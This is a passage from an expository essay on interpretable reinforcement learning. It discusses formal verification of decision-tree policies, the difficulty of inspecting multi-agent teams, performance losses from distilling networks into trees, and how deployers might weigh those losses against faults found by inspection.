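Here $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$, and $Y_0$ contains the states with the ball in the upper half. The condition $\phi_t$ requires each state to follow from the previous one according to the tree and the motion of the ball. The large $\wedge$ means that all 40 conditions hold, and the large $\vee$ means that the ball is back in the upper half at at least one of the 40 steps.

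The tree compares features with thresholds, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so the whole formula breaks down into linear inequalities. Bastani and colleagues gave the formula to Z3, a *solver* (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions), to look for a game that starts correctly but in which the ball never returns. The solver prints such a game if one exists; otherwise, the claim is proved.

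Z3 found a fault in the tree, which had scored perfectly in test games. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss. By studying this example, Bastani and colleagues found a group of situations in which the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one test at the top of the tree to select a safer action in those situations. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked. After either change, Z3 proved that the agent never loses, and no check took more than about five seconds.

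The neural teacher did not lose from that starting position, so the copying probably introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues note, however, that they could not tell whether the teacher loses from some other position.

This small example shows a complete inspection. Test games missed the fault, but the solver produced a failing case. People used that case to find the cause in a tree of 15 tests, and the solver confirmed the repair. The people only had to explain one failure, which is much easier than deciding whether any failure exists.

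The paper's other proofs cover less:

| Tree | What Bastani and colleagues established | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving to the right | the pole stays up for the first ten steps | the rest of the run |
| Cart-pole, balancing in place | the pole settles upright after very small disturbances | larger disturbances |
| Atari Pong, 769 nodes | how far five observations can change before the action might change | whether the action is right, and whether the agent can lose |

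Both cart-pole results rely on approximations of the physics. For balancing in place, the first tree had a perfect score but was not stable, because it kept the pole from falling without ever bringing it to rest. Its neural teacher had the same defect. To get a tree whose stability could be proved, Bastani and colleagues had to train another one to copy a conventional controller that engineers design for stability.

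The researchers had no equations for how Atari Pong moves, so they could not even state the claim that the agent never loses. A traffic engineer may likewise have a traffic simulator but no equations for how the traffic moves.

The Atari checks took under three seconds for each observation. A standard tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same observations and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Kohler and colleagues object that the two kinds of policy were checked with very different software, so the times don't isolate the effect of the policy's form. That seems fair, and the gap could be narrower with today's tools. A comparison between two trees is cleaner. A perfect-scoring tree made with DAgger had about ten times as many nodes as VIPER's and took more than ten times as long to check.

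### Why a team is harder to check than one agent

A decision tree of depth four has up to 16 leaves, so a single agent is always in one of at most 16 cases. A team's behaviour depends on which leaf each member has reached. Three trees of depth four have up to

$$16 \times 16 \times 16 = 4{,}096$$

combinations of leaves, and three trees of depth six have up to $64^3 = 262{,}144$. For seven junctions with trees of depth four, the figure is about 268 million.

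An engineer who spent one minute on each combination would need 68 hours for the three smaller trees and more than two working years for the three larger ones. Many combinations can never occur, because the agents observe the same world. For example, if agent 1 has reached a leaf that requires agent 2 to be on agent 1's right, agent 2 can't be at a leaf that requires agent 1 to be on agent 2's right. But a person has to notice each of these contradictions, and the remaining combinations may still be far too many to read.

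The count is less of an obstacle for a computer. The toy Pong tree's 16 leaves allow about $10^{48}$ sequences over 40 steps, but Z3 still finished in seconds because it rules out large groups of cases at once. For a claim about a single moment, a program could go through all 4,096 combinations. For example, to find out whether agents 1 and 2 can drive into each other from adjacent positions, it would take every pair of leaves in which agent 1 moves right and agent 2 moves left, collect the tests on both paths, and add the condition that agent 2 is just to the right of agent 1. Each case is then a short list of inequalities, and a standard solver can check whether any arrangement of agents and landmarks satisfies them all.

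Claims about a whole run are harder to prove. Whether three agents eventually cover three landmarks depends on up to 25 consecutive joint decisions, the agents' momentum, and what each agent can see. The proof must include all of this, and the number of variables grows with every agent. If the agents see only part of the state, the formula must also specify what is hidden from each one.

The engineer also has to decide what to prove. In Pong, the paddle obviously should not miss the ball. For traffic signals, no policy can guarantee that every vehicle waits at most two minutes if unlimited traffic arrives, so the claim needs a limit on arrivals. If the limit is too low, the proof won't cover the hour after a football match. Good coordination is even harder to put into a formula, particularly when several divisions of labour would be acceptable.

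After repairing the policy at one junction, the engineer also has to redo every proof that relied on the traffic that junction used to send to its neighbours.

Farooq and Iqbal's work on drones shows that checking a small team is possible when the world is a simple grid. As in Pong, a calculation found the failure (the drones did not specialise), and reading the trees helped to explain it. But the researchers read the trees themselves, and neural networks still controlled the drones.

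### What nobody seems to have tried with practitioners

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have had practising domain experts, such as traffic engineers or air traffic controllers, inspect the policies of a team of learning agents for faults. The closest studies each lack an essential part of this. The participants in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* were probably students and had no fault to find. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) gave people a debugging task, using queries to investigate a simulated highway driver, but there was only one agent and they examined its behaviour rather than a readable policy.

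*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used the raters closest to domain experts. Three developers of a training environment for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances, rated 54 automatically generated hypotheses for clarity and usefulness. They had built and debugged the system, so they could recognise a helpful observation, and their notes singled out descriptions of long-term strategy as very helpful. But there were only three raters, none was an outside practitioner, and they did not judge whether a team of agents was ready to deploy.

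The missing experiment would not be especially difficult to run. Researchers could take the decision trees that control a corridor of junctions, remove a waiting limit from one, and make two others send traffic into the same short road. Some engineers would get the trees and a simulator, and others only the simulator. The researchers would count the faults each group found, the false alarms and the hours spent. Some corridors should contain no planted fault, so that an engineer who rejects everything doesn't appear to be good at finding faults.

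Faults that involve two trees matter most here, and the defenders in Milani and colleagues' work would be a convenient first case. Researchers could show people IVIPER's pair of trees, which both focus on the same target, and MAVIPER's pair, which mostly do not. They would ask which pair will leave a target uncovered, without showing the scores.

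## What readable policies cost a team in performance

Readable policies sometimes lower a team's score. HYDRAVIPER's trees did about 18% worse than their teacher networks in cooperative navigation, but they shortened the queues in Ingolstadt. Neural partners scored highest overall in Overcooked, while concept policies won far more simulated games of tag than ordinary networks did. These results vary too much for an average to be of much use to a deployer. Knowing where a loss comes from is more useful, because some losses are avoidable.

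### Trees that are too small or badly fitted

A tree of depth four can distinguish at most 16 kinds of situation. If a good strategy needs to distinguish more, the tree has to treat some of them alike. Chen and colleagues tested this by varying the depth of HYDRAVIPER's trees in cooperative navigation. Trees of depth four performed better than those of depth two or three, but also slightly better than those of depth five. The pattern was the same in their other three tasks.

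Depth five must have done worse because training failed to find the best tree, not because of the size limit. A depth-five tree can reproduce any depth-four tree by adding tests whose two branches lead to the same action, so the best depth-five tree is at least as good as the best depth-four tree. Chen and colleagues suspect that they had too little data to coordinate the larger trees, since they ran this test with only 500 training episodes instead of the usual 5,000. With more simulation, deeper trees might outperform shallower ones.

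Single-agent studies more often find that performance rises with policy size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, a 2025 paper on heating controllers, compared trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests and found that the larger trees earned rewards closer to the teacher's. Lopsided trees, which the method built step by step, generally came closer to the teacher than full trees with the same number of tests.

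On some tasks, even a tree too large to read performs much worse than its teacher. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed trees up to 1,024 leaves, but the trees scored 5,023 against the teacher's 8,898 on one simulated running robot, and 1,815 against 3,917 on another. They attribute the gap to the cap on the number of leaves. These robots need six continuous joint forces at every step, and a leaf with a fixed output can supply only one combination of them. This problem doesn't arise for a traffic signal, where the policy only has to choose among three phases.

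Ringer and Tokic also pruned trees gradually and measured the score along the way. In one version of the lunar lander task, a tree with 1,024 leaves reached 90% of the teacher's reward, one with 126 leaves reached 62%, and one with 32 leaves reached 78%. The scores varied a lot, so the improvement from 126 to 32 leaves may be partly luck. Still, stopping at 126 leaves would have missed a smaller tree that scored better.

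Some of the loss comes from the fitting method. CART chooses one test at a time, and Xiong and colleagues note that it can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best tree. Suppose an agent should move if its landmark and its teammate are on opposite sides of it, and stay put if they are on the same side. If all four combinations are equally common, testing either the landmark's side or the teammate's side leaves "move" and "stay" evenly mixed in both branches. Neither test helps on its own, so CART may pick an irrelevant feature, even though a tree of depth two could solve the problem perfectly. Coordination often depends on such relations between an agent's own situation and a teammate's.

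### Slanted boundaries built from steps

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so each test can only draw a boundary at a fixed value of that feature. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) points out that such trees work poorly when the right boundary is slanted.

A decision tree that tests one queue at a time can only approximate a simple traffic rule that gives the green light to the road with the longer queue. On a graph of one queue against the other, the rule's boundary is a diagonal line. Suppose each queue is equally likely to fill any share of its road, independently of the other. A tree with one test, "Is the main road more than half full?", picks the wrong road 25% of the time. A tree of depth four can use three tests to find which eighth of its range the main-road queue is in, and a fourth to compare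 the side-street queue with the middle of that eighth, which reduces the error to about 3%. But this comparison uses all four levels, so the tree cannot also consider waiting times or whether there is space beyond the junction.

A test on the difference between the two queues would do the same job exactly. Kohler and colleagues, who built INTERPRETER, found that tests on combined features, such as a player's current horizontal position minus its previous one, were critical for matching the teachers on Atari games. They argue that such tests remain easy to understand, which seems right for a difference between two similar quantities but not for a weighted sum of all 18 numbers in a cooperative navigation observation.

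An engineer can often get the benefit while keeping single-feature tests by adding a few meaningful differences between features to the inputs. Adding every difference is less practical, because 18 features have 153 pairs. Kohler and colleagues ran out of memory on some games when they combined features, and scores improved substantially once they left out features that never changed.

### Information the student never receives

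A reactive tree can't use anything the agent saw earlier. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) compared neural policies with and without memory in 37 cooperative scenarios and found that memory gave a statistically significant advantage in 16. Yet in all 37, the trained policies' actions depended to some extent on the past. A tree may therefore have trouble copying a teacher with memory, even in a task where memory gives no advantage. Before fitting any trees, a team can train a second network without memory and use it as the teacher if it scores as well as the first.

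Teachers may also have better sensors than their students. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, describe an agent crossing a grid with obstacles. The teacher sees every neighbouring cell and can walk to the goal without turning. The student sees only the three cells in front of it, so it needs to turn to look around. It can't learn this by imitation, because the teacher doesn't need to turn.

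More data can't close this kind of gap. Suppose two situations look identical to the student, but the teacher goes left in the first and right in the second. If the first makes up 60% of cases, a student with a fixed action for each observation will disagree with the teacher at least 40% of the time. Mammadov and colleagues avoid the gap by training the teacher on a representation that keeps only what both teacher and student can observe, so the teacher has to learn behaviour that the student can reproduce. They report better results than strong baselines in several environments, though their experiments used a single agent and neural-network students.

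A team can have a further problem if one central teacher chooses everyone's actions. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, give an example in which three agents must each name a number and the total must be 10. The central teacher picks 3 or 4 at random for the first agent, 3 for the second, and whatever completes the total for the third. It always succeeds. Students that copy it separately learn that the first agent says 3 or 4 equally often and that the third does too, but nothing links the two choices:

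| First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

The students succeed half the time, although each reproduces its part of the teacher's behaviour with exactly the right frequencies. A fixed plan of 4, 3 and 3 would always succeed. Li and colleagues therefore keep the central teacher's behaviour close to what separate agents can do while the teacher is still learning. They report that the resulting policies consistently beat strong centralised training methods across 43 tasks.

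This can't explain the loss in cooperative navigation, where the teachers already act separately on their own observations.

### How mismatches add up

Suppose each student chooses its teacher's action 90% of the time, independently of the others. In a team of three, all the students then match their teachers at $0.9^3 = 73\%$ of steps, and in a team of seven, at $0.9^7 = 48\%$. For all seven to match 90% of the time, each would have to match 98.5% of the time.

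Real mismatches are unlikely to be independent. Farooq and Iqbal's drones, for example, had most of theirs when several drones were close together. The overlap makes a large difference:

| Team | Mismatches always coincide | Independent | Mismatches never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | 90% | 73% | 70% |
| Seven agents | 90% | 48% | 30% |

An inspector should therefore measure how often the whole team matches instead of multiplying individual figures.

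If each of three agents independently differed from its teacher on 10% of steps, all three would match their teachers at all 25 steps of cooperative navigation in only about one run in 2,700. Trees with this error rate would therefore be useless if every mismatch ruined a run.

Many mismatches do no harm. An agent below and to the left of its landmark can go up and then right, or right and then up, and arrive at the same time. The stepped tree for two queues is wrong only when the queues differ by less than a sixteenth of a road's capacity, so its mistakes reduce performance very little.

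A team can do better when two agents differ from their teachers than when only one does. Suppose the teachers send agent 1 to landmark A and agent 2 to landmark B. If both students go to the other landmark, neither matches its teacher, but the team still covers both landmarks. If only one student switches, half the actions match, but both agents go to the same landmark and collide.

A simple model's agreement with its teacher is a poor substitute for measuring its score. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* reports examples from two single-agent Atari games. In Road Runner, a tree that matched its teacher only 54.7% of the time scored slightly better than the teacher. In Ms. Pac-Man, a different kind of simple model matched its teacher 82.9% of the time but scored poorly.

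### Is there a general trade-off?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about predictions from structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past offences. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data.

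Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that many datasets allow a large number of different models that perform about equally well, so some of them are probably simple. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect. Noise makes a simple good model more likely, because no model, however complex, can predict the random part of an outcome. Rudin accepts that the argument is weaker for problems without much noise, such as recognising a chair in a picture, where very large neural networks dominate.

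Others think difficult tasks do impose a trade-off. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns scheduling policies as programs, includes a theorem that deeper programs make stronger policies possible. But it limits the depth to four because people find large programs hard to understand. Poupart and colleagues argue that readable forms may also rule out complex teamwork.

These positions are partly compatible. A larger tree or program can represent any policy that a smaller one can, so a size limit can never raise the best achievable score. Rudin argues that the limit often lowers that score by too little to matter.

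It is less clear how far the point carries over to teams. Rudin's argument gives little reason to expect a small tree to match every action of a teacher that always acts the same way in a given situation, because copying such a teacher is a problem without noise. It gives more reason to expect a small tree to earn a high reward, since many policies may earn about the same. For example, three agents can divide three landmarks in six ways, and some divisions may be easier to write as short rules. But the agents must all use the same division, so designers can't just choose the simplest good policy for each agent separately.

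Noise might also help explain why trees lost no performance in Ingolstadt, where traffic is irregular, but did worse in cooperative navigation, where little is random apart from the starting positions. The evidence for this is weak, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Rudin also objects to judging all decision trees by CART, which dates from 1984. HYDRAVIPER fits its trees with CART, so better trees of the same depth may exist for cooperative navigation. Chen and colleagues designed the method so that another tree-fitting algorithm can replace CART, which would make it fairly easy to test whether better trees exist.

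### What 40,000 small policies show

The broadest evidence on the trade-off in reinforcement learning comes from a study of single agents, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. Kohler and colleagues took trained networks from a public collection and copied them into about 40,000 simpler policies: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, decision trees that test weighted sums, and very small neural networks. The tasks were classic control problems, simulated robots and four Atari games.

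One study measured readability without human participants by rewriting each policy as plain code and measuring its running time and size. Without the rewriting, policies of the same type got nearly the same readability score however many parameters they had, because a software library can carry out hundreds of multiplications in one fast operation.

Trees were more readable than networks when judged by time, but networks could be more readable when judged by size. The results can differ because a tree uses only a few of its tests for any one decision, while a network uses all its weights.

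The main results were mixed:

- On the lunar lander task, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing reward.
- In Pong, only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game.
- The best compromise in Pong was a tree, but in lunar lander it was a small neural network. No type of policy was best on every task.
- No student solved Seaquest, where the agent observes 180 numbers.

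On average, student policies nearly always matched their teachers on the classic control problems but not on the robot tasks or Atari games. The number of observed features was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. This suggests that readable policies may be harder to get in larger teams, because an agent that observes its teammates gets more inputs as the team grows.

The study supports the claim that readability need not reduce performance, at least by its measurements. But a small neural network can count as readable in this study even though its weights mean nothing to a domain expert, so the lunar lander result is weaker evidence about policies that an engineer could check. The study also didn't test whether several readable policies work well together.

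Kohler and colleagues also set some of the thresholds for solving a task to suit the available teachers. For a hopping robot, the usual threshold was 3,800, but one of the teachers scored only 2,200, so they set it at 2,000. A student could then count as solving the task with little more than half the usual score.

### When the student beats its teacher

A student can score higher than the network it copies because the copy isn't always exact. A small tree can't represent all of the teacher's odd actions in rare situations, so it may replace them with the action that works in most similar situations. If the teacher chooses its actions partly at random, a tree that always takes the most probable action also avoids some of the bad ones the teacher takes by chance. Picking the best of many candidate trees can also raise the score, and may have done so in Ingolstadt.

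The teacher's quality then determines how impressive the result looks. Ringer and Tokic copied teachers for two versions of the lunar lander task, in which a score of 200 counts as success:

| Version | Teacher's score | Tree's score | Tree as a share of teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines switch on or off | 149 | 233 | 156% |
| Engines have adjustable thrust | 262 | 236 | 90% |

The two trees score almost the same, yet one appears to beat neural networks easily and the other to fall short of them. This is mainly because the first tree's teacher network hadn't learned the task properly. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. They may be right, but a better-trained network would make the comparison fairer.

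The same caution applies to the Ingolstadt result, because HYDRAVIPER's trees beat one kind of neural controller after 500 episodes of training, but Chen and colleagues did not compare them with a conventional signal plan. A city should compare the trees with its current signals and with the best network it could realistically deploy. It should also report absolute figures, such as average delay in seconds, because a ratio to the teacher's performance does not show whether the teacher performed well.

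### Weighing a lower score against hidden faults

If a loss remains after better inputs, other tree sizes and a more suitable teacher, the deployer has to compare it with the faults that inspection might prevent. In its simplest form, the readable policy is the better choice if

$$L < (p_N - p_R)\,C.$$

Here $L$ is the yearly cost of the lower score and $C$ is the cost of a serious fault. The probability that such a fault causes harm within a year is $p_N$ for the neural policy after thorough testing and $p_R$ for the readable policy after the same testing plus inspection and repair.

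Suppose a corridor's trees cause 20 more vehicle-hours of delay per day than the networks, or 7,300 a year. If a serious fault would do as much harm as 50,000 vehicle-hours of delay, the trees are worthwhile only if they lower its yearly probability by about 15 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from inspection if the networks have already passed thorough tests. If the trees added only one vehicle-hour a day, a reduction of less than one percentage point would be enough.

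Without studies of practitioners inspecting readable policies, a deployer can't calculate how much inspection reduces harm from faults. But they can work out how large the reduction would have to be to justify the lower score, and ask whether that is plausible. It is more likely to be plausible for a corridor of junctions than for a single junction with strict limits on waiting times. If the lower score consists of extra collisions, the deployer should count them as harm on the same scale as the faults.

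The first comparison of scores may also understate the value of being able to read a policy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms all performed within 1% of each other. Readable models let power engineers comment on the results, which helped the team correct problems in the data and abandon false assumptions. These changes improved the predictions significantly.

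Something similar could happen with a team of agents. An engineer who notices that no tree tests waiting time may find that the agents never received it as an input. Adding it could improve both the trees and the networks, so it makes sense to compare their scores again after inspection and repair. Inspecting the trees could therefore help the city even if it chooses the networks.
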